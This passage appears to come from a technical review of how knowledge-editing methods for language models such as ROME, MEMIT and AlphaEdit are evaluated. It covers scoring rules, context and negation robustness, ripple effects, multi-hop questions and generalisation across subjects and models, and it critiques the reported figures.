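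Cutting an edited model's answer short can hide very different faults. Asked who won the first Nobel Prize in physics, one model correctly wrote "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen" but then repeated the name over and over. The judge is instructed to mark a repeated answer as incorrect. Another model answered a question about April Fools' Day with "April 1st", as intended, but then contradicted itself by claiming that April 1st ends at noon on April 2nd.

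A user would be unhappy with either reply, so the judge's strictness makes sense for a test of practical usefulness. But 38.5% is therefore the rate of clean, correct replies. The share of edits that changed the model's answer is probably higher, though we can't tell by how much without counts of each kind of fault.

### When the scoring rule picks the winner

Pohl, Ploner and Akbik (2025), in *Towards a Principled Evaluation of Knowledge Editors*, found that the choice of scoring rule can change how editors rank. They compared MEMIT with three other ways to give a model new facts: LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights; an in-context editor, which writes the new facts into the prompt; and a retrieval editor, which adds only the four stored facts closest to the question. They used 2,048 examples from each dataset and made 16 edits at a time.

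On CounterFact with GPT-J, MEMIT came first under the dataset's own rule, which only requires the new answer to be more probable than the old one. It scored 86.6%, against 80.0% for the runner-up. With teacher forcing it came last, with 31.2% against 39.1% for the in-context editor. In free generation it came third, 2 points ahead of LoRA, although the paper's text describes it as the worst there too. A researcher would therefore recommend MEMIT only if they relied on CounterFact's own rule. These scores pool several kinds of test prompt, including paraphrases and neighbours, so they do not measure efficacy alone.

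The ranking also depends on how many edits are made at once. On zsRE with 64 edits, the in-context editor scored 77.1% and MEMIT scored 73.1%. With 512 edits, the in-context editor's score fell to 54.9%, while MEMIT's was 73.8%. The in-context editor has to fit all the new facts into the model's limited input, and any that don't fit are left out.

Pohl and colleagues scored free generation by string matching, which looks for the expected answer anywhere in the text and can credit a model by accident. Given the prompt "Alcide De Gasperi worked in", with "Rome" as the expected answer, an edited model wrote that he had sat in the Italian parliament for over 30 years. Three sentences later it added that he was born in Rome, and this was counted as a success. In another case, the model correctly named lithium as the main mineral in lithium batteries, but the capital L prevented a match. The answer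 was counted as correct only because "lithium" appeared in a later sentence.

Such false positives become more common in longer answers, especially beyond about 30 tokens. The researchers measured them by rating the answers to 200 test prompts by hand. They chose many answers in which a match first appeared late in the text, so the error rates are probably higher than on ordinary answers. With answers of 24 tokens, string matching agreed with the human ratings 88% to 92% of the time, depending on the dataset. A judging model with 32 billion weights agreed slightly more often, at 90% to 96%, but one with 7 billion agreed only 63% to 76% of the time. A judging model therefore needs to be checked against human ratings before it is relied on.

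### A sentence before the question

These tests usually present the edited fact on its own, but in practice a question about it will often come in the middle of a conversation or document. Park, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Context-Robust Knowledge Editing for Language Models*, placed a sentence before each CounterFact prompt and measured how often the edit still worked. They counted an edit as successful only if, within 50 tokens, the model gave the new answer and did not mention the old one.

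The table shows their results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct after 1,000 MEMIT edits. The examples come from an edit that changes Michael Jordan's sport from basketball to soccer.

| What the preceding sentence mentions | Example | Unedited model | After MEMIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| No preceding sentence | | 1.3 | 90.9 |
| The subject | Michael Jordan | 1.1 | 86.4 |
| The old answer | basketball | 0.4 | 46.4 |
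| Something related to the old answer | FIBA | 0.9 | 72.7 |
| The new answer | soccer | 40.1 | 93.6 |
| Something related to the new answer | football | 13.0 | 88.0 |

A single sentence that names the old answer cuts the success rate by about half. Even an indirect reminder lowers it by 18 points, and a related word or name alone has as large an effect as a full sentence built around it. The unedited model passes 40% of the time when the preceding sentence contains the new answer, so a test that includes such hints would credit the editor with successes it did not cause.

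Some of the loss probably comes from the scoring rule. If a model says that Jordan plays soccer after a sentence about basketball, but then mentions basketball again, the rule counts it as a failure. Park and colleagues defend the rule because edited models do sometimes give the new answer and later return to the old one. But when they checked only the first 10 tokens, MEMIT scored 86.5% after reminders like "FIBA", compared with 72.7% over 50 tokens. A shorter window gives the model less text in which to give the new answer, so if the two experiments are otherwise comparable, the higher score must come from cases where the old answer appeared after the first 10 tokens.

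The 10-token test also included a control with random sentences before the question, after which MEMIT scored 92.4%. Related content therefore lowered the score somewhat more than extra text alone did. The drop was larger when the sentence came from the user in a chat format, where the score fell to 73.9% after reminders of the old answer.

An edit that survives every context may still be a bad one. EMMET, a relative of MEMIT, kept 78.0% of its edits even when the prompt named the old answer. But it left only 14.7% of neighbouring answers intact, compared with 34.7% for MEMIT, and the model's scores on general tests collapsed. A badly damaged model may repeat the new answer because it can no longer produce much else.

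### Negated prompts

Liu and colleagues negated the statement itself rather than changing its surroundings. They used nine locate-then-edit methods to write 2,000 facts from each of four datasets into two models, in batches of 100. The edit statement and the test prompt could each be plain ("is") or negated ("is not"), giving four combinations. The table shows how often Llama-3-8B-Instruct's answer exactly matched the edited one after AlphaEdit.

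| Dataset | Plain edit, plain test | Plain edit, negated test | Negated edit, negated test | Negated edit, plain test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CounterFact | 95.6 | 73.1 | 96.0 | 83.0 |
| zsRE | 94.2 | 87.5 | 93.6 | 86.8 |
| MQuAKE | 91.4 | 53.4 | 89.8 | 73.2 |
| Wiki-Counterfact | 65.4 | 4.2 | 64.2 | 36.2 |

A high score is a bad sign when the edit and the test disagree, whichever of the two contains the negation. For example, a model that has learned that Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue is *not* English should not answer the plain prompt with "English". On CounterFact, AlphaEdit's models still gave the edited answer in 83% of such cases.

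Liu and colleagues suspect that the edited model takes a shortcut, linking the subject to the new answer and largely ignoring the words in between. This is plausible because the edit changes the value at "Darrieux", before the model reaches "is" or "is not", and the search for that value does not reward making "English" unlikely after the opposite wording.

The results do not support the paper's claim that all nine methods collapse on all four datasets. On Wiki-Counterfact, the methods gave the new answer for only 4–8% of negated prompts and 65–78% of plain ones. On zsRE, they gave it for 83–89% of negated prompts. The paper's discussion says that scores for mismatched prompts are usually higher on Wiki-Counterfact than on the other datasets, but its table shows the reverse. A shortcut that ignores negation cannot by itself explain a range from 4% to 89% in the same model, so something about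 the datasets, perhaps the form of their prompts, must also matter.

The models may not have understood the negation, despite their low exact-match scores. A model that had absorbed the edit should prefer the old answer after "is not", because the old answer is now false. But by the more lenient probability rule, the new answer beat the old one on 76% to 81% of the same Wiki-Counterfact prompts. In most of these cases, the model gave the wrong answer a higher probability but wrote something else. The same edits therefore look nearly harmless under exact matching and like failures under the probability rule.

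The study's biggest gap is that it reports no negation results for an unedited model, even in the appendix, so it cannot show how much of the problem the edits caused. Suppose the unedited model completes "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is not" with "French" and makes the same mistake on 70% of such prompts. The 73% after editing would then mean that the model treats the new answer much as it treated the old one, which is arguably what a successful edit should do. If the unedited model made the mistake on only 10% of the prompts, the shortcut explanation would be much more plausible. Testing the unedited model would require no further edits.

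The paper also summarizes each row as an average difference between the matched and mismatched combinations. Some of these averages are wrong, so the raw scores are safer to use. For PMET on zsRE, the paper prints 9.4, but the four differences beside it average 6.3.

### True or false

Liu and colleagues also turned each edited fact into a statement, such as "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is English", and asked the model whether it was true. This tests the same knowledge, but the correct answer is now "True" instead of "English". On CounterFact, models edited with AlphaEdit answered "True" in 76.5% of cases, the highest score of the nine methods but below AlphaEdit's efficacy of 95.6%. EMMET scored lowest, at 46.1%. On MQuAKE no method scored above 35%, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct generally did worse than Llama.

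This drop is harder to attribute to trouble with negation, since the statements contain none. But the way the researchers selected cases lowers the scores. They excluded statements the model called true both before and after the edit, since those answers could not be credited to the edit. They did not exclude statements the model called true before the edit and false afterwards, so these count as failures.

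Suppose, for example, that the unedited model calls 40 of 100 statements true. After editing, it calls true 48 of the 60 it had rejected and 32 of the 40 it had accepted, which is 80% of each group. The rule drops those 32 but keeps the other 8 of the 40 as failures, so the score is 48 out of 68, or 71%. Excluding all 40 would give 48 out of 60, or 80%.

The test also needs statements that should be false after the edit, such as "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is French". Without them, a model that answers "True" to everything gets a perfect score. EMMET's results for Qwen on MQuAKE suggest that this is a real concern. EMMET produced the new answer for only 38.2% of prompts but scored 74.1% on fact-checking, while the other methods scored 12% to 17%. An editor that made the model more likely to say "True" would produce this pattern, but the published figures are not enough to confirm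 that explanation.

### What a wrong choice can show

Gu and colleagues' multiple-choice test has the model answer a question by choosing between the answer it gave before the edit and the new one. One version also includes an option to say that it is uncertain. When a model writes the new answer in free generation but does not choose it in this test, they call the result "surface compliance" and take it as a sign that the edit has not changed the underlying memory.

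AlphaEdit largely passes this test. Its model chose the new answer 79.4% of the time, compared with 33.7% for the unedited model. RLEdit and UltraEdit reached only 41.9% and 37.3%, even though both had scored well above the unedited model in free generation. Elsewhere, the paper describes these two as scoring below the unedited model, and its appendix does not make clear which questions each result covers, so exactly how they compare with the unedited model is uncertain. Either way, their edits had little effect on which answer the model chose.

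A wrong choice from a list of options is compatible with two explanations. The old fact may still be stored, with the edit only pushing the model towards certain words when it writes an answer. But choosing a letter from a list is also a behaviour with its own influences, so the edit may instead have changed what the model stores about the subject, in a form that helps it write the answer but not recognise it among options.

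This test only loosely tracks what a model would otherwise say, since even an unedited model can write one answer and choose another. Gu and colleagues kept only questions on which the model's original answer differed from the new one and passed a consistency check. The unedited model still chose the new answer a third of the time, so it chose its original answer at most 66% of the time. The model edited with AlphaEdit chose its edited answers more reliably than the unedited model chose its original ones. This comparison is not quite fair, because the new answers in this dataset are the true ones, and the unedited model may have recognised some of them from its training.

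The format of the options matters too. In a separate check on the unedited model, swapping the order of the two answers made little difference, but adding the "uncertain" option raised the share of new answers from about 40% to about 50%. If the model's preference between the two answers were fixed, an extra option could only take choices away from them, so this preference depends partly on how the question is laid out. The researchers did not report the same check for the edited models.

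The paper also tests the models with short passages to read before choosing an answer. When a passage supported the old answer, the model edited with AlphaEdit chose the new one only 5.9% of the time. The paper treats such reversals as a sign of fragile memory. But the prompt includes an instruction to use the given information, and the unedited model also readily followed its passages, choosing the new answer 88.5% of the time after reading text that supported it. The reversals can therefore be explained by instruction following, regardless of what the model has stored.

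Without passages, AlphaEdit's edits carried over to multiple choice. The format therefore cannot explain the poorer results of RLEdit and UltraEdit, whose edits are narrower in at least this respect. To link that narrowness to memory, researchers would first need to know how often a model writes and chooses the same answer for unedited facts. If the two answers matched 95% of the time for those facts, a rate near 40% after editing would show that the new facts work differently from ordinary ones, but not that the old answer had survived in the weights.

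## Tests of related and neighbouring facts

After an edit, a model can pass every test of the edited fact and still give answers that cannot all be true. If an edit changes who the model names as a person's mother, the model's answers about that person's siblings should change too, but its answer about their job should not. Papers use "ripple effects" for both the changes that should follow from an edit and damage to answers that should have stayed the same.

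### One edit and its consequences

Suppose that, according to a model, Tom's mother is Ruth, and an edit changes this to Helen. According to the same model, Helen comes from Leeds and has a daughter called Alice, and Tom is a dentist.

| Question | Answer that fits the edit | Kind of test |
|---|---|---|
| Who is Tom's sister? | Alice | Logical consequence |
| Who is Helen's son? | Tom | Inverse relation |
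| Where does Tom's mother come from? | Leeds | Two-step question |
| What is Tom's job? | Dentist, as before | Unrelated property |

Three of these questions mention Tom, so the model will retrieve the new value that ROME wrote for his name. In the question about his job, that value can only make the answer worse. The inverse question starts from Helen, whose key is different, so the edit is unlikely to change the answer. This fits Meng and colleagues' finding that ROME's edits work in only one direction.

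A two-step question can also refer to Tom without naming him, as in "Who is the mother of Mary's husband?" The model then has to identify the husband as Tom internally, and it may do so only in layers after the edited one.

### RippleEdits

*Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) introduced RippleEdits, a benchmark built from Wikidata, a public database of facts. It has 4,000 edits: 2,000 recent facts, 1,000 random ones and 1,000 about popular subjects. For each of 54 relations, the researchers listed the other relations that depend on it and wrote rules for the new answers. One rule is that if Tom and Alice are siblings and Alice's mother is Helen, then Tom's mother is Helen. Each edit has 19 to 27 test questions on average.

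The questions cover logical consequences, both kinds of two-step question, other names for the subject, and properties of the subject unrelated to the edit. They also test whether adding an answer, such as a new award, erases the earlier ones.

Three weight editors averaged between 38% and 66% on models from GPT-2 XL to the 20-billion-weight GPT-NeoX. Questions that only use another name for the subject raise these averages, since every editor scored at least 86.8% on them. On GPT-2 XL, ROME scored 26.5% on logical consequences, about 38% on each kind of two-step question, and 37.6% on unrelated properties. The researchers tested only questions that the model had answered correctly before the edit, so the last score means that the model got well over half of the questions about unrelated properties wrong after ROME's edits, although those answers should not have changed.

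Results also varied with the subjects chosen. ROME's score for logical consequences on GPT-J was 53.8% for random subjects and 5.5% for popular ones, perhaps because popular subjects have many more facts connected to them.

For comparison, Cohen and colleagues left the weights unchanged and put the new fact in the prompt, after the words "Imagine that". On the 7-billion-weight LLaMA, this method scored 29 points higher than ROME. The model could therefore work out many of the consequences when the fact was in the prompt.

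The benchmark excludes edits that fail to change the intended fact, so two editors' scores can be based on different edits. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) applied the benchmark to 100 edits of popular subjects and warns against comparing the scores directly, because they cover from 18 to 99 edits. If each edit supplied one question, a score of 50% from 18 edits would have a 95% interval from 29% to 71%.

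### Questions with several steps

*MQuAKE* (Zhong, Wu and colleagues, 2023) tested longer chains of facts. Its benchmark has 9,218 cases with invented changes and 1,868 with real ones, such as a new British prime minister. In one case, the question is where the employer of WALL-E's creator has its headquarters. The true answer is Emeryville, because Andrew Stanton created the film and his employer, Pixar, is based there. Two edits make James Watt the film's creator and move his employer, the University of Glasgow, to Beijing, so the expected answer becomes Beijing.

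The table shows results for GPT-J on a subset of 3,000 invented cases, with the edits for each case made separately. All figures are percentages. MEND trains a second network to produce the weight changes.

| | Edited facts recalled | Cases with every single fact recalled | Multi-step questions | Multi-step, with written reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | | 100.0 | 40.5 | 39.5 |
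| Limited fine-tuning | 46.9 | 26.5 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| MEND | 73.2 | 60.4 | 8.0 | 11.7 |
| ROME | 88.3 | 84.6 | 7.4 | 19.9 |
| MEMIT | 96.2 | 91.3 | 7.0 | 11.8 |

After ROME's edits, the model could recall every fact in the chain in 85% of cases but answered only 7% of the questions correctly. The unedited model's score, in the first row, is a fairer standard than 100%. Zhong and colleagues kept only chains whose facts GPT-J could recall, yet the unedited model combined those facts correctly only 40.5% of the time. Even that figure overstates how often the model answers correctly, because a case counts as correct if the model gets any one of three versions of its question right. If the three attempts were independent, a model that got 16% of individual questions right would score 41%.

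A model can get a multi-hop question wrong because the edit was lost, another fact in the chain was damaged, or the model failed to combine the facts. *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (2026) separates these causes by scoring the edited fact, the unedited fact and the full question. It also splits two-step questions by whether the edit affects the first step (240 cases) or the second (359). *PokeMQA* (2023) counts an answer as correct only if every intermediate answer matches the expected chain. This excludes answers that are right by luck, but it only works when the model writes out its steps.

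The editors and the model in the table above all date from 2022 or earlier. JNO, a newer editor, changes the facts along a chain together while trying to protect neighbouring facts. In *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026), JNO beat the next best method by 9.4% in relative terms on 200 MQuAKE cases with LLaMA3-8B. Its advantage grew from 6.3% on two-step questions to 15.8% on four-step ones. This test only required the new answer to be more probable than the old one, whereas Zhong and colleagues required the model to produce the answer, so the two sets of scores cannot be compared.

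### Letting the model reason

Ye, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization*, argue that the usual tests measure the wrong ability. These tests measure what they call direct generalisation, in which the model has to continue a phrase such as "The birthplace of Tom's mother is" with the right word. In compositional generalisation, the model can combine the edited fact with others it already has, using reasoning skills it learned in training. They therefore asked edited chat models multi-step questions as a user would, without telling them to reason step by step. A judging model scored each reply from 0 to 5 for agreement with the edit, and they converted the scores to a 100-point scale.

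| | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 3.4 | 5.0 | 6.4 |
| Fine-tuning | 17.8 | 16.6 | 49.6 |
| MEND | 9.6 | 21.6 | 43.0 |
| ROME | 55.0 | 64.6 | 65.8 |
| MEMIT | 52.0 | 57.6 | 60.8 |

ROME dates from 2022, so scores this high are evidence against the view that its edits cannot support reasoning. However, they are average marks, not percentages of correct answers. On Qwen3.5-9B after ROME's edits, 56.7% of replies to multi-step questions got full marks and 24.2% got zero.

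About 81% of that model's correct replies worked through the chain step by step. A model that first writes "Tom's mother is Helen" can then use that sentence to answer an ordinary question about Helen. Such a reply shows that the model can use the new fact in its reasoning, which is what most users need, but it is weaker evidence that the edit changed any direct association between Tom and Leeds.

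Ye and colleagues also find that stronger models do better, but they tested only four models and did not isolate the effect of the chat format. Their direct test on multi-step questions measures how often the edit's new object wrongly beats the correct answer. This is not simply the reverse of the judge's score, so the two scores can't be compared directly. Asking the same questions in both formats and judging all the replies in the same way would show how much the format matters.

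The same edits considerably damaged other facts about the subject. When the researchers asked about a different relation, the new object was more probable than the correct answer in 51% to 67% of cases after ROME and 70% to 75% after MEMIT. In the family example, "Helen" would be more probable than "dentist" as the answer to a question about Tom's job. The unedited models made this mistake in at most 6% of cases.

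### Neighbours with the edited subject in view

CounterFact's neighbourhood prompts never mention the edited subject. In *Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models*, Hoelscher-Obermaier, Persson and colleagues (2023) introduced CounterFact+, a version that states the edit before each of these prompts. After the Darrieux edit, for example, the model has to complete "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is English. The native language of Montesquieu is". The answer should still be French. The table shows the percentage of prompts for which the old object was still more probable than the new one.

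| | GPT-2 XL, original prompts | GPT-2 XL, CounterFact+ | GPT-J, original prompts | GPT-J, CounterFact+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 78 | 52 | 83 | 63 |
| Limited fine-tuning | 71 | 38 | 79 | 54 |
| ROME | 76 | 14 | 79 | 33 |
| MEMIT | 77 | 32 | 82 | 40 |

The unedited GPT-2 XL also loses 26 points, probably because language models tend to repeat words they have just seen. ROME loses 62, so about 36 of those points are due to the edit. The extra sentence also moves limited fine-tuning from last to first among the three editors on GPT-2 XL.

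This failure does not require overlapping keys. The prompt also contains "Darrieux", so attention can carry the strong new value from her name to the end of the text even if Montesquieu's key is unaffected. The researchers call such edits "loud facts". In their opening example, an edit that moved the Louvre to Rome led GPT-2 to complete "Obama was born in" with "Rome" whenever the prompt mentioned the Louvre first. AlphaEdit's 67.9% on neighbouring facts comes from the original prompts, so it does not measure this problem.

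The standard score also ignores every word except the old and new objects. Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues therefore added neighbourhood KL divergence, which compares the full set of next-word probabilities before the edit, P, with those after it, P*:

NKL = Σ P(w) log(P(w)/P*(w))

The sum runs over every word or fragment w in the model's vocabulary, and it is zero if the edit leaves the probabilities unchanged. Suppose an edit moves the probabilities of French, English and German from 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3 to 0.3, 0.1 and 0.6. French is still more probable than English, so the standard test records no damage, although the model would now answer "German". The divergence is 0.21. On GPT-2 XL, ROME's average divergence was about 22 times as high on CounterFact+ as on the original prompts, while limited fine-tuning's was only a third higher.

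It is also hard to choose which neighbouring facts to test. *CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos* (2026) distinguishes damage to other facts about the same entity from damage to facts that merely have similar internal representations. The latter can seem unrelated to human readers, so tests that select neighbours by entity often miss them.

### Several edits to one subject

People who update a model will often need to change several facts about one subject, such as a footballer's club and country of residence. CounterFact averages only 1.1 records per subject, too few to test this. *Related Knowledge Perturbation Matters* (Duan, Duan and colleagues, 2025) introduced S2RKE, which has 22,064 records about 4,503 subjects, an average of 4.9 each.

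One study made a series of edits and then tested the first one. With ROME, MEMIT and PMET, the first edit did much worse when the last edit had the same subject than when it had a different one. The study repeated each comparison 30 times with different facts. Shared subjects hardly affected fine-tuning, MEND and a third method, but these were also less effective at editing to begin with.

The update formula explains the interference. ROME's key does not depend on the relation, so an edit to Tom's mother and an edit to his job use the same k∗. A matrix gives only one output for each input, so the second edit replaces the value that the first one wrote, and the model still names the new mother only if the second value happens to produce that answer too. If an editor writes both facts at once by least squares, with values v₁ and v₂ and nothing else to preserve, the best output for the shared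 key is their average, (v₁ + v₂)/2, which is not guaranteed to produce either answer. Duan and colleagues confirmed that two keys for the same subject had a cosine similarity near 1 in GPT-J.

A later method, MEMIT-Merge, searches for a single value that produces all of a subject's new answers. In *Beyond the Covariance Trap*, Liu, Si and colleagues (2026) found that facts written this way often fail when the test prompt is an instruction or question instead of the original statement. They proposed an editor called RoSE and tested it against others on 2,000 instruction-style questions from S2RKE.

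| | Qwen2.5-7B efficacy | Qwen2.5-7B paraphrases | Llama-3.1-8B efficacy | Llama-3.1-8B paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 26.0 | 38.7 | 22.4 | 41.2 |
| MEMIT | 50.5 | 44.7 | 35.9 | 44.4 |
| AlphaEdit | 63.8 | 49.6 | 34.3 | 44.1 |
| MEMIT-Merge | 75.5 | 52.8 | 75.1 | 58.5 |
| RoSE | 86.7 | 63.8 | 87.3 | 66.9 |

AlphaEdit did very well on separate subjects, but on paraphrases with Llama it scored barely higher than the unedited model. The editors' specificity scores were all within about a point of the unedited model's.

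The paper attributes part of the failure to C, the covariance matrix that ROME and MEMIT use to limit an edit's effect on old keys. Rewording a prompt changes the subject's key slightly, and multiplying by C⁻¹ can enlarge that difference along directions that are rare in ordinary text. On Qwen2.5-7B, rewording moved the edit's contribution to the output by 26.1 units on average. When one value stored several facts, the model gave the new answers reliably only if random disturbances stayed below about 23.3 units, compared with 92.9 for a single fact. Replacing C with the identity matrix reduced the movement from rewording to 17.4 units.

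The measurements support this explanation better than the paper's mathematics does. The edit moves the output only to the extent that the change in the key overlaps with the edited keys, after C⁻¹ has rescaled them. The derivation assumes this overlap is roughly zero, which would mean the edit barely moves the output. The drop from 26.1 to 17.4 is evidence that C matters, but replacing C with the identity matrix may also change how strongly the update protects old keys overall. A good control would scale the two matrices to the same size. C can help explain only why edits fail on new wordings, since two edits with the same key would compete whichever matrix the editor used.

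### When the right answer is undetermined

Any test of propagation must specify what else is true after the edit. Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024), in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, argue that this is often impossible. If an edit makes Obama and Trudeau compatriots, they could both be American, both Canadian or both from somewhere else. Philosophers have proposed choosing the possible world most similar to the actual one, but there is often no clear way to decide which world that is.

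The family example has the same problem. If Ruth has another son, Ben, an edit that makes Helen Tom's mother leaves it unclear whether Ben is still Tom's brother. They may share a father, or the edit may mean that Tom grew up in another family. The answer to MQuAKE's WALL-E question is even less certain. In a world where James Watt created a Pixar film, he might well have worked for Pixar, so "Emeryville" would be a reasonable answer. The benchmark marks that answer wrong because it holds Watt's employer fixed.

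The same objection applies to specificity scores, because a property that the benchmark treats as unrelated may reasonably change after an edit. For example, if someone had a different mother, they could also have a different nationality. A rational person's conclusion would also depend on their other beliefs, and Hase and colleagues knew of no editing study that had checked the model's other beliefs.

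To get a definite standard, they built an artificial world in which the right probabilities can be calculated. They trained a small model, with 83 million weights, on 204 million tokens of text about this world. Some properties depend on others, so where someone studied affects their likely occupation. The probability of an occupation after an edit is

p(occupation) = Σ p(occupation | school) × p(school)

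If a model, after an edit, assigns a 95% probability to a woman having attended a university where 60% of graduates become politicians, and 5% to her having attended one where 10% do, it should assign a probability of 0.95 × 0.6 + 0.05 × 0.1, or 57.5%, to her being a politician.

The edits always worked on the prompt used to make them. But when the most likely answer to a dependent question should have changed, the model gave the new answer only 1% of the time. This is strong evidence that the edits failed to propagate in that model, although the standard for what should change involves a choice. The expected answers were calculated using knowledge of which properties depend on which, and the model had to infer that from text. Without that knowledge, it could be reasonable to keep an occupation that the text had stated directly. The small model also broke basic rules of logic before any edits,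 and Hase and colleagues accept that a larger one might do better.

Most benchmarks could sensibly score different consequences differently. Tom's mother comes from wherever Helen does, so exact scoring is fair there as long as the test states that Helen's own history is unchanged. For Ben, the scorer should accept several answers or compare probabilities. Real changes avoid much of the difficulty because the answers can be checked against fact, which makes MQuAKE's 1,868 real cases valuable.

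### Why an edit fails to spread

Suppose the edited fact has a clear consequence, the edited model gives that fact correctly when asked directly, and the unedited model could answer the corresponding question about the old fact. If the edited model then gets a question about that consequence wrong, the new fact is not integrated with the model's other knowledge in the way the old fact was. This conclusion needs no theory of how the model stores facts, but it leaves the cause open. Hase and colleagues list three possibilities: the editing method may be at fault, the model may be poor at keeping its answers consistent, or it may be imitating its training text without trying to be consistent.

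There are also several competing explanations that are more specific. *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (2026) attributes two-step failures to training that writes a new fact as an answer to produce, when the second step needs it as an entity to look up. *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories* (2026) reports that Qwen3 and Llama 3.1 models applied new knowledge better when training presented it as background stories than as isolated facts. *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?* (2024) relates propagation to gradient similarity, the degree to which training on one fact would push the weights in the same direction as training on another. Even if this similarity predicts which edits spread, the correlation would not show that it causes them to spread.

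The fault can also lie in a routine setting such as the learning rate. Ye and colleagues point out that many different sets of weights fit the edited prompt equally well, so fitting it never determines how the model answers a question outside it. ROME and MEMIT search for the new value with a learning rate of 0.5, which produces vectors far outside the model's normal range. With the rate lowered to 0.01, plain MEMIT beat a version with three extra constraints designed to prevent overfitting. Someone who tested only the default rate might have blamed the whole locate-then-edit approach.

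Another explanation is that the old fact survives and the edit merely suppresses it. Cohen and colleagues' error analysis gives this only limited support. They classified 200 wrong answers from each of three models edited with ROME. The models gave the original answer in 20% to 27% of these cases, and otherwise declined to answer or gave a different wrong answer. If the old fact took over whenever the question changed, the original answer should have appeared more often. But an edit could also disrupt a surviving fact enough that the model gives neither the old answer nor the new one, and counting wrong answers cannot rule that out.

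## Whether findings hold for other subjects, models and numbers of edits

Any study of how far edits spread is limited to particular subjects, a particular model, a certain number of edits and one version of the code. Anyone who applies its result to a different setup assumes that the differences either don't matter or can be corrected for.

### What it takes to carry a result over

The computer scientists Judea Pearl and Elias Bareinboim developed a theory of transportability, which describes when such corrections are possible. Under this theory, we can apply a result to a new setting if we know which relevant features differ there and have the data to adjust for them.

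Suppose an editor succeeds on 95% of facts about obscure people and 60% of facts about famous ones. A study in which 80% of the subjects are obscure will report a success rate of 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 60%, or 88%. A company whose users mostly ask about famous people might have the reverse mix, and it should expect 0.2 × 95% + 0.8 × 60%, or 67%. The general rule is

success in the new setting = Σ (success rate in group g) × (share of group g in the new setting)

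The rule assumes that each group's success rate is the same in both settings, and that the study tested every group that occurs in the new one. If the researchers edited only facts about obscure people, reweighting cannot recover the rate for famous ones, however many facts they edited. Reweighting also cannot recover the rate for a model the study did not test. A researcher who wants to predict what an edit will do in that model needs some reason to think that it processes the fact in the same way as the tested models.

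### Well-connected subjects

The effects of an edit seem to depend partly on how many facts the model holds about the subject. Takahashi, Kamoda and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Side Effects of Rank-One Knowledge Editing*, trained small GPT-2-style models on artificial facts, so they knew exactly what each model had learned. Each artificial world had 200 entities and 50 relations, and every fact was a sentence of three tokens. In one world, any two entities were equally likely to be linked, while in the other a few entities had many links and most had few, which is closer to real knowledge. After training, the models recalled about 99% of the facts. The researchers then edited facts with ROME and measured how far accuracy fell.

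In the uneven world, accuracy fell more after edits to subjects with more links. The rank correlation between number of links and fall in accuracy was 0.82 in the 6-layer model, 0.89 in the 12-layer model and 0.94 in the 24-layer model. In the even world, it was only 0.26 to 0.33. The paper describes these weaker correlations as not significant, but its table gives p-values of 0.0002 or less. They would be somewhat weaker anyway, because subjects in the even world differ less in how many links they have.

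The strong correlations may arise because facts about a well-connected subject are more fragile, or because there are more of them to spoil. If every edit spoils half of the other facts about its subject, an edit to a subject with 40 other facts spoils 20 and an edit to one with 4 spoils 2, even though each fact is equally likely to be spoiled. This difference alone would produce the correlations if the researchers computed accuracy over the whole world. A well-connected entity also appears in more training sentences, so the design does not separate the effect of connections from that of frequency.

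The same experiments show that an edit's measured side effects depend heavily on which other facts a study checks. In the 24-layer model of the uneven world, only 17% of answers about the edited subject stayed correct, compared with over 99% of answers about other subjects with the same relation. CounterFact's neighbourhood prompts also test other subjects, so a good score on them is weak evidence that the edited subject's remaining facts are intact. The 99% figure is probably too high for real text. Each artificial entity has its own single-token names, whereas two French actresses may have similar keys because of everything else they have in common.

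*On the Robustness of Editing Large Language Models* (2024) also found, in real models, that popular facts are easier to recall but harder to edit effectively. This is consistent with the earlier RippleEdits result that ROME's edits to popular subjects carried over to far fewer logical consequences than its edits to random subjects. Researchers should therefore not assume, without new tests, that a success rate for obscure subjects applies to famous ones.

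The choice of new answer can matter as much as the choice of subject. *Representation Shattering in Transformers* (2024), another study with artificial facts, varied how far the new answer was from the true one. With MEMIT, accuracy on one group of recall questions fell by about 2 points at the smallest distance, 49 at the next and 57 at the third. ROME, AlphaEdit and PMET also did more damage at larger distances. If real models behave similarly, an editor will look much safer on a dataset whose edits move people to a neighbouring country than on one whose edits move them across the world.

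### Facts that the model gets wrong

CounterFact's edits replace true facts with false ones, but most people who want to edit a model want to correct its mistakes. Standard datasets of true facts may include facts the model already gets right. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Can Knowledge Editing Really Correct Hallucinations?*, tested an unedited Llama2-7B on three such datasets and found that it scored 47%, 37% and 61%. On the third, an editing method that scored 96% had raised the score by only 35 points.

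HalluEditBench contains only facts that the model being tested had answered wrongly. To build it, researchers started with 143,557 Wikidata triples in 26 topics, removed questions with several right answers, and asked each of three models the rest. Each model made between 12,619 and 14,366 errors. Because the models made different mistakes, each has its own test set, drawn from about 2,000 of its errors.

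One form of fine-tuning, FT-M, scored almost 100% on the three older datasets but only about 60% on HalluEditBench with Llama2-7B and Mistral-7B. The HalluEditBench facts may be harder to edit, perhaps because the models saw less about them in training. The scoring may also differ. HalluEditBench compares the model's own answers with the right ones, while the preliminary test followed an earlier paper's procedure, and such procedures often use teacher forcing. Scoring both sets of facts in both ways would separate these two explanations. The starting score of zero cannot explain the gap, since a perfect editor would still reach 100%.

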